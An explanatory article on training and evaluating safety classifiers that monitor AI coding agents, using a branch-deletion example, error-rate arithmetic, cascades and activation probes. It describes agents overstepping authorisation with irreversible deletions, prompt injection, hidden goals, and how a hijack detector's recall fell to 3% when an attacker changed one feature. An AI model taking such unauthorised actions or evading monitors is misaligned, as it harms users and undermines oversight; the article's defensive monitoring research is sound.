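# Training safety classifiers for AI agents with few labelled examples and tight time limits

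## What an agent safety classifier does and why labelled examples are scarce

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files, browse the web or send messages. An agent safety classifier is a second model that scores what the agent receives, writes or is about to do, and flags anything that scores above a threshold. A flag can block an action, call in a person or mark the session for later review. Developers have few recorded cases of agents doing harm to train these classifiers on, and the classifier has to reach a verdict before the harmful command runs.

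A user asks a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project, and there may be copies of it on the user's machine and on a server shared by the team. The agent finds the old branches on the shared server and prepares a command to delete them, but the user may have meant only the local copies. This example comes from *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the classifier that approves or blocks actions in the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic wants the deletion blocked because the request was vague and the command would destroy work irreversibly.

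### What the classifier judges, and when

The full record of a session (user messages, model text, tool calls and tool results) is its trajectory. A step is one proposed tool call, judged together with what came before it. A classifier can judge the whole trajectory or part of it, and the correct label depends on which part it judges. The request to clean up old branches is harmless on its own, and so is the command that lists them. The delete command is the first harmful step, and once it has run, the whole trajectory counts as unsafe. *AgentDoG* (2026), a framework for diagnosing agent risks from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, counts a trajectory as unsafe if it has at least one unsafe step, however innocent the agent's closing message looks. A trajectory in which the agent meets a risk and handles it properly counts as safe.

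*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the classifier's input in each case. To judge step *t*, the classifier gets the user's request, the descriptions of the available tools, the earlier actions with their results, and the proposed action. To judge a completed trajectory, it also gets the result of that action and everything that followed. The step-level task is harder in one respect, because the classifier must assess the deletion without seeing what it did.

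Checking smaller units of text allows earlier verdicts. Language models produce text in tokens, each a word or a fragment of one. The streaming classifier in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) first assesses the user's request, then labels each output token safe, unsafe or potentially controversial as the model generates it. *SentGuard* (2026) places its checks at the ends of sentences instead. Checking every token gives the shortest delay, but it requires one classifier call per token and often means judging an incomplete thought. Waiting for the complete response gives the classifier all the context, but it can't intervene before the model has finished.

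Labels can also apply to chunks, which are passages that each cover one request, action or explanation. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to divide recorded sessions into chunks and label each one. Suppose the agent writes that it will delete the branches on the server, and then issues the command. Both can belong to the same harmful chunk. If they do, a classifier whose score jumps at the written sentence has correctly detected the harm early. If only the command were labelled harmful, the same alert would count as a false alarm.

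A classifier can first act inside the agent's working loop before the model reads a tool result. Anthropic scans web pages, files and command output at this point, and adds a warning if the content looks like an attempt to take over the agent. A streaming classifier acts while the model writes. A check on a proposed tool call acts just before the call runs, which is the last chance to prevent damage such as deleted branches. A review of the finished session comes too late to prevent that damage, but it can take minutes instead of a fraction of a second, and the cases it finds can become training examples.

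### Why an agent does something dangerous

Anthropic gives four reasons an agent might take such an action, and any of them could lead to the branch deletion. The agent may be overeager, pursuing the user's real goal but going further than the user would approve, such as by extending a local cleanup to the shared server. It may make an honest mistake about what its action will affect, such as by treating a colleague's branch as its own. It may be misled by prompt injection, which means instructions hidden in material the agent reads that try to redirect it. Or the model may pursue a goal of its own. When Anthropic described its classifier, it reported no cases of this last kind in practice, though it tests every model it releases for them.

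Harm can also come from deliberate misuse by the user. A departing employee could type the same request to destroy a team's work. With the other causes, a classifier can compare the action with what the user authorised. Here the user authorised the harm, so the comparison shows no mismatch, and the classifier needs a policy about which ends are acceptable. For computer security, Alfano and colleagues treat writing patches as always harmless, stealing credentials as always harmful, and scanning a network as harmful only when the purpose is malicious.

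Their classifier targets misuse, while Anthropic tuned its own to catch overeagerness and honest mistakes. High recall on one problem is weak evidence of high recall on the other, even when both classifiers review the same kinds of command.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A classifier usually produces a score between 0 and 1, and the threshold turns that score into a verdict. Suppose a classifier scores 10,050 steps, of which 50 are harmful, with these invented results:

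| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful steps | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless steps | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it misses, here 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 40 of 140, or about 29%. False alarms outnumber real catches by more than two to one, even with a false-positive rate of 1%, because harmless steps are so common.

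A lower threshold catches more harm but also raises more false alarms, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. To calibrate the threshold, a developer decides what share of harmless cases the classifier may flag and picks the cut-off score that gives this share. This requires no harmful examples. Alfano and colleagues allow flags on at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a validation set. A single token above the threshold flags the whole session, so this limit is far stricter than allowing flags on 5% of tokens.

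AUC summarises performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful step scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. AUC can make a classifier look better than it is. If 200 of 10,000 harmless steps score above every harmful step and the other 9,800 score below every harmful step, the AUC is 0.98. But a threshold that flags only 1% of harmless steps falls among those 200, so recall is zero.

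### Three designs

A large language model prompted with a written policy needs the least training data. Anthropic uses a fixed prompt with slots for what to trust, what to block and which exceptions to allow, and ships it with more than twenty blocking rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents models that reason from a policy the developer supplies. Developers can then change the policy by editing a document. However, a large model has to run for every check. According to TechInformed, OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that computing requirements and delay can limit always-on use, and that classifiers trained on large labelled sets can still do better on some complex risks. Even if a prompted model needs no labelled examples for training, it needs them for testing.

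The second design is a smaller text model trained on labels. For *AgentDoG*, the Shanghai laboratory fine-tuned general language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on trajectories paired with safety labels. This training raises the probability that the model gives to the correct label. OpenAI says that traditional classifiers respond quickly and cost little to run, but that collecting enough examples can be slow and expensive and a change of policy requires retraining.

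A probe works on activations, the numbers that the agent's own language model computes internally for each token, rather than on text. The simplest version is a linear probe, which gives token *t* the score σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where *h* is the vector of activations for that token. Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and the function σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The probe that Alfano and colleagues built is more elaborate and carries information forward from earlier tokens, but it has only about 350,000 trainable parameters, roughly eleven thousand times fewer than a 4-billion-parameter text model. A probe adds little computation because the agent's model has already done most of it. However, the developer needs access to the model's internals and generally has to train a new probe for each new model.

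Probes used alone have tended to be less accurate than language models that read the text, as Alfano and colleagues acknowledge. Developers often combine the two in a cascade, where a classifier that needs little compute checks everything and passes suspicious cases to one that needs more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to 2001 work on detecting objects in images, in which a layer that needed little compute rejected the great majority of negative examples.

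### Why harmful examples are scarce

Ordinary use of an agent produces plenty of harmless examples. Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' use of Claude Code, but its test set of real overeager actions had only 52 examples. A real harmful example becomes available only if an agent attempts something dangerous in a session, someone notices, and someone saves and labels the record. Anthropic found its 52 in sessions where an employee had refused the action or a later review had flagged it. With so few examples, each one the classifier catches or misses changes measured recall by about two percentage points.

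Dangerous attempts are rare. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding trajectories over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, or fewer than one per 10,000 trajectories, and many of these came from staff deliberately provoking the model. No real conversation reached the highest severity level. Because the rate counts alerts, it excludes any dangerous attempts the monitor missed and may include harmless cases.

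People also don't reliably notice unsafe actions. Claude Code users accept 93% of the permission requests they get, and Anthropic describes how people stop paying attention to what they approve. This fatigue makes an automatic classifier attractive, but it also reduces the data available to train one, because someone who clicks "approve" without reading doesn't produce a refusal that a developer could turn into a label.

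Collecting more sessions helps only up to a point. According to *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), real trajectories are costly to collect and hard to scale, and privacy and safety impose further limits. Zheng and colleagues consider writing examples by hand too expensive to cover the range of tools, contexts and risks that agents meet. *ToolSafe* (2026), which also checks tool calls before they run, lists limited supervision as one reason unsafe calls are hard to detect from interaction logs.

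The correct label often depends on what the user authorised. If the user had written "delete the merged branches on the server too", the same command would be harmless. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the documentation for Claude Code, requires an approval to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push", which permits the agent to overwrite shared history, does not lift a block, because it does not name the branch. A labeller who sees only the command cannot tell whether the user authorised it. Classifiers also misjudge authorisation. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its classifier had correctly identified the danger but then treated a loosely related remark as consent.

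Whether an action is safe can also depend on local rules. In *LiSA*, Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) give the example of co-workers sharing information, which is fine for routine coordination but may be improper if it includes a client's insurance details. They expect a deployed classifier to receive only occasional corrections, some of them wrong because users disagree with one another, misidentify the cause of a failure, or report a preference as a safety problem.

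Judges disagree even when they can see the full record. For the 500 generated trajectories in the test set that accompanies *AgentDoG*, four language models from different developers all agreed on whether the trajectory was safe in 273 cases. Two human experts reviewed each of the other 227, and a third settled disagreements. Alfano and colleagues instead leave a chunk unlabelled unless every branch of their labelling procedure leads to the same answer. This keeps doubtful labels out of training, but it also means that their recall figures cover the clearer cases.

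### When no verdict arrives

A classifier that checks tool calls before they run sometimes returns no result because it times out or the connection fails. A fail-open system then lets the action run, while a fail-closed system blocks it.

The software company Algolia made the guardrails in its agent product fail open, so a classifier outage does not disrupt the agent. Claude Code fails closed when it relies on server checks. According to Anthropic, it denies the action if such a check times out, and it can stop the agent's turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict. Cisco AI Defense's *Fail modes* leaves the choice to the operator, but recommends failing open on developers' laptops, where Claude Code often runs, and failing closed in strict production systems.

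Failing open could lead to the loss of the shared branches, while failing closed would only require a retry. The choice also affects the error rates. Suppose 5% of checks by the classifier in the table time out, equally often for harmful and harmless steps. If the system fails open, recall drops from 80% to 76%. If it fails closed, it stops 81% of harmful steps, but the share of harmless steps it blocks rises from 1% to about 6%.

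## What calculation shows about small samples, rare harms and time limits

Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code let through 17% of the 52 real overeager actions in its test set and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. From these rates, one can roughly estimate how the classifier would perform over a million actions and how often it would interrupt a long session. The arithmetic is simple, but the assumptions are harder to justify, especially that the test cases are independent of one another and resemble the cases the classifier handles in use.

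### Nine misses in 52

A 17% miss rate on 52 actions means nine misses. Another 52 actions of the same kind might have produced six misses, or thirteen. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If the method is sound, its 95% intervals contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples.

The textbook interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed rate and *n* the number of cases. For nine misses in 52 it gives 7% to 28%. It relies on a large sample, however, and Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, used simulations to check how it does on small ones. With fewer than 50 cases and a high true rate, the supposed 95% intervals often contained that rate less than 90% of the time, and sometimes 60% or less. For small tests of language models, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova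 (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is:

centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

half-width = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *z* = 1.96, *n* = 52 and *p* = 9/52, the centre is 19.6% and the half-width 10.2 points, so the interval for the miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 70% to 91%. The centre is above the observed 17% because the formula in effect adds about four imaginary cases, half of them misses, which pulls the estimate towards 50%.

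Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many examples. For a classifier with 85% recall, Anglin calculates that a 95% interval of plus or minus 10 points takes 51 harmful examples, 5 points takes 199, and 2.5 points takes 786. These figures are for the Agresti–Coull interval, which is closely related to Wilson's.

The textbook formula for a confidence interval fails when a classifier makes no errors. One language model that Alfano and colleagues tested flagged none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, so the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the result were certain. Wilson's upper limit in this case simplifies to *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), or 3.84/3,220.84, which is 0.12%. The data are therefore compatible with a rate as high as one false alarm in about 840 sessions.

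### Repeated runs are not new cases

A developer who runs each of 52 harmful scenarios ten times can report 520 verdicts, but the later runs add little. If the classifier mistakes a particular remark for consent, it will probably do so in most of the ten runs.

The standard correction for repeated runs is to divide the number of verdicts by the design effect, 1 + *ρ*(*B* − 1), which gives the effective number of cases. *B* is the number of runs per scenario, and *ρ* is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between scenarios. If *ρ* is 0.5, the design effect for ten runs is 5.5, so 520 verdicts from 52 scenarios are equivalent to about 95 independent ones. If each scenario gives the same verdict on every run, *ρ* is 1 and the effective number of cases is 52, the number of scenarios.

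Related cases can provide much less information than the same number of independent ones. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tests language models on strategic games, using repeated trials that share a prompt and a game. Confidence intervals that accounted for this sharing were a median of 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals, which treated the trials as independent. Because interval width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, this is like having about one-seventeenth as many cases.

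Anthropic's figures may be averages over several runs. That would explain why the first stage of its classifier missed 6.6% of the 52 overeager actions, or about 3.4 actions, which isn't a whole number. Averaging reduces the effect of randomness in the classifier's answers, but the test set still covers only 52 actions.

Harmless sessions can be related too. Alfano and colleagues note that their error estimates don't account for any dependence between coding sessions from the same software project. If that dependence produced a design effect of 2, the upper limit after zero flags would be 0.24% instead of 0.12%.

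### Harmless examples for the threshold

Harmless examples are easy to collect, but developers need a great many of them to set a strict threshold. With *N* harmless examples and a target false-positive rate of *f*, the expected number above the threshold is *N* × *f*. At a rate of 0.1%, the expected number of false positives from 10,000 examples is ten.

A classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag one of 1,000 harmless examples on average, so a single unusual example can determine the cut-off. It would flag none of the 1,000 about 37% of the time. Even ten false positives in 10,000 examples give only a rough estimate of the rate, with a Wilson interval of 0.05% to 0.18%. Narrowing the interval to between 0.08% and 0.12% takes about 100,000 examples.

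Real targets are this strict. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sets thresholds that flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Alfano and colleagues had 3,846 harmless sessions for calibration. Their 1% limit allowed 38 flags, but a 0.1% limit would have depended on about four sessions. Coarse scores also make calibration harder. A language model that scores sessions with whole numbers from 0 to 100 gives many of them the same score. Under the 1% limit, one such model flagged only 23 sessions because ties kept it from using all 38 allowed flags.

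Developers therefore need enough harmless examples as well as enough harmful ones. With 500 harmful examples and 1,000 harmless ones, a developer could measure recall at a given threshold to within three or four percentage points, but could not tell whether the false-positive rate at that threshold was 0.1% or several times that.

### Precision when harm is rare

Let *π* be the base rate, meaning the share of actions that are harmful, *R* the recall and *F* the false-positive rate. Then:

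precision = *πR* / (*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, so that a million actions contain 100 harmful ones. With Anthropic's recall of 83%, the classifier catches 83 and misses 17. It also flags 0.4% of the 999,900 harmless actions, or about 4,000, so its precision is about 2% (83 out of roughly 4,083). Nobody has measured the rate of harmful actions well. The alert rate in OpenAI's internal monitoring suggests that one in 10,000 isn't absurdly low, but that alert rate counts conversations rather than actions.

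The base rate matters a great deal, as the table shows for three classifiers. The first has Anthropic's error rates, the second has a tenth as many false positives, and the third has the rates that *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of rogue agent behaviour, reports for a language model acting as judge.

| Harmful actions | Recall 83%, false positives 0.4% | Recall 83%, false positives 0.04% | Recall 95.4%, false positives 5.6% |
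|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 68% | 95% | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 68% | 1.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.0% | 17% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.02% |

If one action in 10,000 is harmful, perfect recall would raise the first classifier's precision only from 2.0% to 2.4%. The wide uncertainty about its recall matters little here, because any recall from 70% to 91% gives a precision of about 2%. Its false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 12,000 for half of its alerts to be correct.

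Axelsson (1999) made this argument about intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The paper imagines a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 2% would be real. Axelsson, who assumed these numbers rather than measuring them, concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such systems more than the detection rate does, and expected staff to learn to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong.

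Agent benchmarks tend to make harm look common. *StepShield* calculates a precision of 60% for its judge, but 8.1% of its test cases are harmful. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict misconduct before it happens, adjusts precision to a base rate of 8%, a figure taken from the share of malicious user queries. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) reviewed eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and that none of the eleven varied that share. One of the detectors they built had an AUC of 0.879, but its precision would be 7.6% if 2% of sessions were attacks, and 0.4% if 0.1% were.

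The false-positive rate also depends on the kind of harmless session. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are easily mistaken for attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 11.7% when the harmless sessions were all ordinary and 3.9% when they were all hard negatives. A single false-positive rate is an average over some mixture of the two, so a team whose agents produce many hard negatives will get more false alarms than that average.

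Whether a precision of 2% is tolerable depends on what happens after a flag. If a person reviews every flag, they have to read 4,083 alerts per million actions to find 83 harmful ones, which is a lot of reading. In Claude Code, a false alarm usually causes only one retry, because the agent receives the denial and looks for another way.

### False alarms over a long session

If each harmless action has a chance *f* of triggering a false alarm and the verdicts are independent, the chance of at least one alarm in *n* actions is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With *f* = 0.4% and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰, or 33%. For 1,000 actions it is 98%.

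The share of sessions with a false alarm depends on how errors are correlated within a session, though the expected number of false alarms stays at *n* × *f*, or 0.4 per session of 100 actions. If the classifier flags either every action in a session or none, only 0.4% of sessions have an alarm, but if alarms never fall in the same session, 40% do. In practice errors tend to cluster, because an unusual task produces many unusual commands. If a tenth of sessions involve such work, with a false-positive rate of 4% per action, and the rest never cause a false alarm, the average rate is still 0.4%. Only about 10% of sessions are then interrupted, with around four alarms each.

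Clustering therefore means that most users see fewer false denials and a few users see many more. Claude Code stops and asks the user to step in after three denials in a row or 20 in total. If each verdict independently has a 0.4% chance of being a false denial, three in a row occur in about six sessions per million. In the sessions with a 4% rate, this rises to about six per thousand, and it would be higher still if the agent retried with a command similar to the blocked one.

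False alarms show some clustering in the results from Alfano and colleagues. Their classifier flagged 0.80% of chunks in harmless sessions. Their published counts imply about 13 chunks per harmless session, so independent errors would have affected roughly 10% of these sessions. The classifier flagged only 5.4% of the sessions, with about two flagged chunks in each. Variation in session length explains part of the gap. In sessions that contained harm, the classifier flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless, but many of those appeared harmful on inspection.

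Assuming that the classifier's errors are independent would also exaggerate how much harm it catches, because a classifier that has mistaken a remark for consent once may well make the same mistake on the next action. If an agent took three harmful actions and each had an independent 17% chance of being missed, all three would be missed only 0.5% of the time.

A developer can instead limit false alarms over the whole session. Allowing a 0.05% chance of a false alarm per action keeps the chance of any false alarm in 100 actions to no more than 5%, whether or not the errors are independent. This requires knowing the number of actions in advance. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit however long the run lasts. That guarantee requires a mathematical model of normal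 behaviour, which would be hard to write for an agent that takes on arbitrary tasks.

### What a second stage costs and what it misses

If the two classifiers in a cascade cost *c*₁ and *c*₂ per case, and the first passes on a share *e* of cases, the average cost is:

cost = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂

In one cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, *c*₁ was about a third of *c*₂ and *e* was about 10%. With *c*₂ set to 1, the cascade uses 0.333 + 0.1 = 0.433 units of compute, 57% less than running the second classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for 0.333/0.433, or 77%, of that compute. Escalating fewer cases could therefore save at most another 23%, while a first stage that used less compute could save far more. If the first stage used no compute and escalated 5.5% of cases, the total would fall to 0.055, about an eighth of 0.433. Cunningham and colleagues report a reduction of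 roughly that size after they replaced the first stage with a probe.

The formula also shows that when *c*₁ is a third of *c*₂, a cascade saves money only if the first stage escalates fewer than two thirds of cases.

The saving has a price in recall. If both stages must flag an action before the system blocks it, then:

recall = *R*₁ × *R*₂|₁

*R*₁ is the first stage's recall, and *R*₂|₁ is the share of harmful cases reaching the second stage that it also flags. The pipeline's recall cannot exceed *R*₁, however good the second stage is. Anthropic's first stage caught 93.4% of the overeager actions and the full pipeline caught 83%, so the second stage cleared about 11% of the harmful actions that reached it. It also cleared 95% of the first stage's false alarms, cutting the false-positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the second stage raises precision from 0.1%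 to 2%.

If either of two stages can let an action through, and each stage catches 90% of harmful actions, the two together will catch between 80% and 90%. They catch 90% if they miss the same actions, 81% if their misses are independent, and 80% if they never miss the same one. Using classifiers that make different mistakes usually helps when a system combines their scores, but here it lowers recall.

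### Mean delay and the slowest calls

The average delay of a cascade follows the same formula as the cost. In an invented example, the first stage takes 0.1 seconds and the second takes 3 seconds. Every action goes through the first stage and 10% also go through the second, so the mean delay is 0.1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.4 seconds. But 90% of actions wait 0.1 seconds and the other 10% wait 3.1 seconds, so no action has the mean delay.

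Engineers often describe slow calls by the 99th percentile, the delay that only 1% of calls exceed. In this example it is 3.1 seconds, almost eight times the mean. If the first stage escalated only 2% of actions, the mean would fall to 0.16 seconds, but the 99th percentile would still be 3.1 seconds. Slow calls accumulate as false alarms do, so a session with 100 independent checks has a 63% chance of including at least one from the slowest 1%.

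The gap between median and 95th-percentile times exists even without a second stage. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a rule-based monitor that makes no calls to a language model. Its median time per recorded session was 7 microseconds and its 95th percentile was 31, both negligible next to several seconds of model time. For a classifier that takes a second or more, a similar ratio could make some verdicts arrive too late.

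In a cascade, a time limit mostly affects the suspicious cases, because they take longest. Suppose 5% of calls to Anthropic's second stage timed out, equally often for harmful and harmless actions. Only about 0.4% of all checks would fail. If the system failed open, recall would drop from 83% to 79%. If it failed closed, the false-positive rate would double from 0.4% to 0.8%. If the time limit were shorter than the second stage usually takes, a fail-open cascade would block almost nothing.

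### New settings and attacks

These formulas all assume that recall and the false-positive rate are fixed, but both can change when the classifier is used on other work. Alfano and colleagues set their classifier's thresholds to give a 5% false-positive rate on validation data. At those thresholds, it flagged 0.56% of harmless sessions in an outside collection of coding work and 19.3% of those from one data vendor, though the second figure has a standard error of almost nine percentage points. *RESCUE* (2026) reports that a robot failure monitor set for a 5% false-alarm rate had a rate of 26.5%.

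Unfamiliar tools can have a similar effect. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the tool names from a detector that had learned from tool sequences, so that every tool looked new, its false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. They also tested a simpler detector on fields of work it had not trained on, and it flagged more than half of the harmless sessions in each. Resetting its threshold with 200 unlabelled sessions from the new field lowered the average false-positive rate to between 22% and 31%.

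Attackers pose a different problem because they don't choose their cases at random. They can search for a kind of action that the classifier misses and then repeat it, so its average performance on past cases may be a poor guide to the next attempt. Abbasi and colleagues tested their simpler detector on 831 attacked sessions and measured a recall of 77% (Wilson interval 74% to 80%). When they changed one feature of those sessions that an attacker could control, recall fell to 3%, though they didn't test whether the altered attacks would still work.

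## Experiments that train on one to a few hundred harmful examples

Anthropic's 52 overeager actions are too few to measure recall precisely, but a classifier can learn something useful from even fewer. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes on one to 150 positive examples, meaning examples of what the probe should detect. Adding many negative examples usually helped when there were very few positive ones. However, their tasks were detecting spam and dishonest answers, and most other experiments at this scale also use ordinary text. The few that test agent actions had more mixed results.

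### Why a few labels can be enough

A probe has little to learn because the language model's training has already produced activations that reflect what a text is about, how hostile it is and much else. If spam and ordinary email differ along some direction in those activations, the probe only has to find that direction. In Llama-3.3-70B, each token has 8,192 activations at a given layer, so a linear probe fits 8,192 weights and a constant, while fine-tuning the whole model would adjust about 70 billion parameters.

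Still, five positive and 340 negative examples are too few to determine 8,192 weights. Infinitely many directions will usually separate the two groups perfectly, and many of them are useless. For example, if all five harmful sessions involve a shared server, a direction that tracks mentions of servers may fit the data as well as one that tracks unauthorised deletion. Harmless sessions that also involve servers rule out the server direction, so extra negative examples can help even when the positive ones stay the same.

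### Two ways to fit the direction

A logistic probe learns its weights *w* and constant *b* by minimising a loss. Let *x*ᵢ be the activations of example *i*, combined over its tokens into one vector (by averaging, for instance), and let *y*ᵢ be +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one. The class-weighted loss is:

loss = ½‖*w*‖² + *C* × Σᵢ *c*ᵢ × log(1 + exp(−*y*ᵢ(*w*·*x*ᵢ + *b*)))

The first term penalises large weights, which determines the choice among the many directions that fit the examples. *C* sets how much the fit counts relative to this penalty. The class weight *c*ᵢ is *N*/(2*N*₊) for a positive example and *N*/(2*N*₋) for a negative one, where *N*₊ and *N*₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples and *N* is their total. With five positive and 1,750 negative examples, each positive example has a weight of 175.5 and each negative one about 0.5, so the two classes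 count equally overall. Without the class weights, the probe could achieve a low loss by giving nearly every example a low score.

The other method needs no optimisation. It averages the activations of each class and checks which average a new case resembles more. Tyagi and Heimersheim used:

score(*x*) = cos(*x*, *a*₊) − cos(*x*, *a*₋)

Here *a*₊ and *a*₋ are the two class averages, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A related method, the difference-of-means probe, sets *w* = *a*₊ − *a*₋ and scores a case as *w*·*x*.

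For a difference-of-means probe, if examples vary around their class average with variance σ² along some direction, the estimated difference between the averages has variance σ²(1/*N*₊ + 1/*N*₋). This is 0.4σ² with five examples of each class. It falls to about 0.2σ² with five positive and 1,750 negative examples, the same as with ten of each. Starting from equal classes, an unlimited supply of negative examples therefore reduces the variance only as much as doubling both classes would. A logistic probe may gain more, because it also learns from the negative examples which directions vary a lot in harmless text.

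*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared logistic and difference-of-means probes on Llama-3.1-8B, with hundreds or thousands of training examples per behaviour. On data unlike the training data, the logistic probe was better at detecting deception (AUC 0.72) and high-stakes conversations (0.77), while the difference-of-means probe was better at detecting sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false claim (0.88). On test examples that resembled the training data, the better probe for each behaviour had an AUC of at least 0.97. The drop on unfamiliar data was mostly larger than the differences between the two methods.

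### Many negative examples, few positive ones

Tyagi and Heimersheim compared two training sets with the same positive examples. The balanced set had an equal number of negative examples, and the imbalanced set had all the negative examples available. For spam, they trained probes on the activations of Google's language model Gemma-2-9b as it processed Enron emails, and the imbalanced set included 1,750 ordinary emails. For honesty, they used Llama-3.3-70B's activations on MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to lie, and the imbalanced set included 340 honest answers.

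They repeated the training with ten random shuffles of the data and held back no positive examples for tuning, since a developer with three examples could not spare any. The table gives the average change in recall, at a 1% false-positive rate, from using the imbalanced set. It covers the five probe designs that had the highest AUC with one to ten positive examples.

| Test data | AUC, 1–10 positives | Recall, 1–10 positives | AUC, 50–150 positives | Recall, 50–150 positives |
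|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages | +0.012 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

With one to ten positive examples, the extra negative examples clearly helped on both main tasks. With 50 to 150, they barely improved AUC but still raised recall on the honesty task by about four percentage points. A developer who cares about performance at a strict threshold might therefore keep the extra negative examples even when AUC hardly changes.

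On the text messages, by contrast, the extra negative examples lowered recall in both ranges. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained these probes on the Enron emails and tested them on a separate collection of spam messages. Recall probably fell because training on 1,750 office emails fits a probe to how office emails vary, which helps little with text messages. For an agent classifier, this suggests collecting harmless sessions from the setting where the classifier will run, rather than from whichever source has the most.

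The benefit also depended on the type of probe. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, had lower AUC on the imbalanced spam data and often had high recall after balanced training. Across Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, probes on larger models generally needed fewer positive examples, although the trend was uneven.

These tests are fairly easy. Spam is a simple concept for a modern language model, and Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only the emails that the model itself could classify correctly when asked. For honesty, they kept only questions that the model had answered correctly before it was pressured. This filtering lets them test specifically whether a probe can find knowledge the model already has, but it removes the doubtful cases that make agent actions hard to judge. They also tried only one layer per model, and a different layer might represent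 a less familiar concept better.

Half of the test cases were positive, so precision on them would say little about precision on agent actions, where harm is rare.

### Extra positive examples written by a model

When there are too few positive examples, a language model can write more. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave GPT-4o-mini between one and ten real spam emails and asked it for batches of up to five new ones that differed in structure. They rejected any batch that contained a duplicate. They call adding five generated emails to five real ones "twofold upsampling".

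Twofold upsampling raised AUC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104 on average for the five best probes, about as much as doubling the number of real emails would have. The best factor is twofold in the paper's text, which averages over those five probes, but threefold in a figure caption that refers to all 13 designs. Upsampling by a factor of 10 or 20 hurt performance, especially when there were very few real examples.

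Tyagi and Heimersheim read the generated emails and found that some were very similar to one another. They suspect that the probes began to learn the generator's style. Class-average probes were affected most, as one would expect, because a hundred near-copies pull the average towards themselves. Probes on sparse features, which recode the activations so that only a few values are active at once, kept improving even at the highest factors.

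Spam is also easy to imitate, and anyone can check whether an imitation is convincing. A generated record of an agent misreading its permissions is harder to check, and pipelines now exist to produce such records. For a developer with a handful of real cases, the spam result supports little beyond adding one or two generated examples per real one.

### Asking the model a question before probing it

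A probe normally reads activations that the model computed for another purpose. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) instead gave GPT-4o a passage followed by a question about the relevant category, such as whether the passage contained violence. They trained a logistic probe on the activations at the last token of this prompt, so the model never has to write an answer. The question is meant to make the model collect information about violence from the whole passage at that token.

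They tested this on 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for harassment and violence, on correct and incorrect answers to factual questions, and on film reviews. They always used balanced training sets. The probe with a question was broadly the most data-efficient method, and its lead over an ordinary last-token probe was widest when labels were scarcest. It also held up at least as well when they trained it on English and tested it on other languages, or trained it on conversations and tested it on other text.

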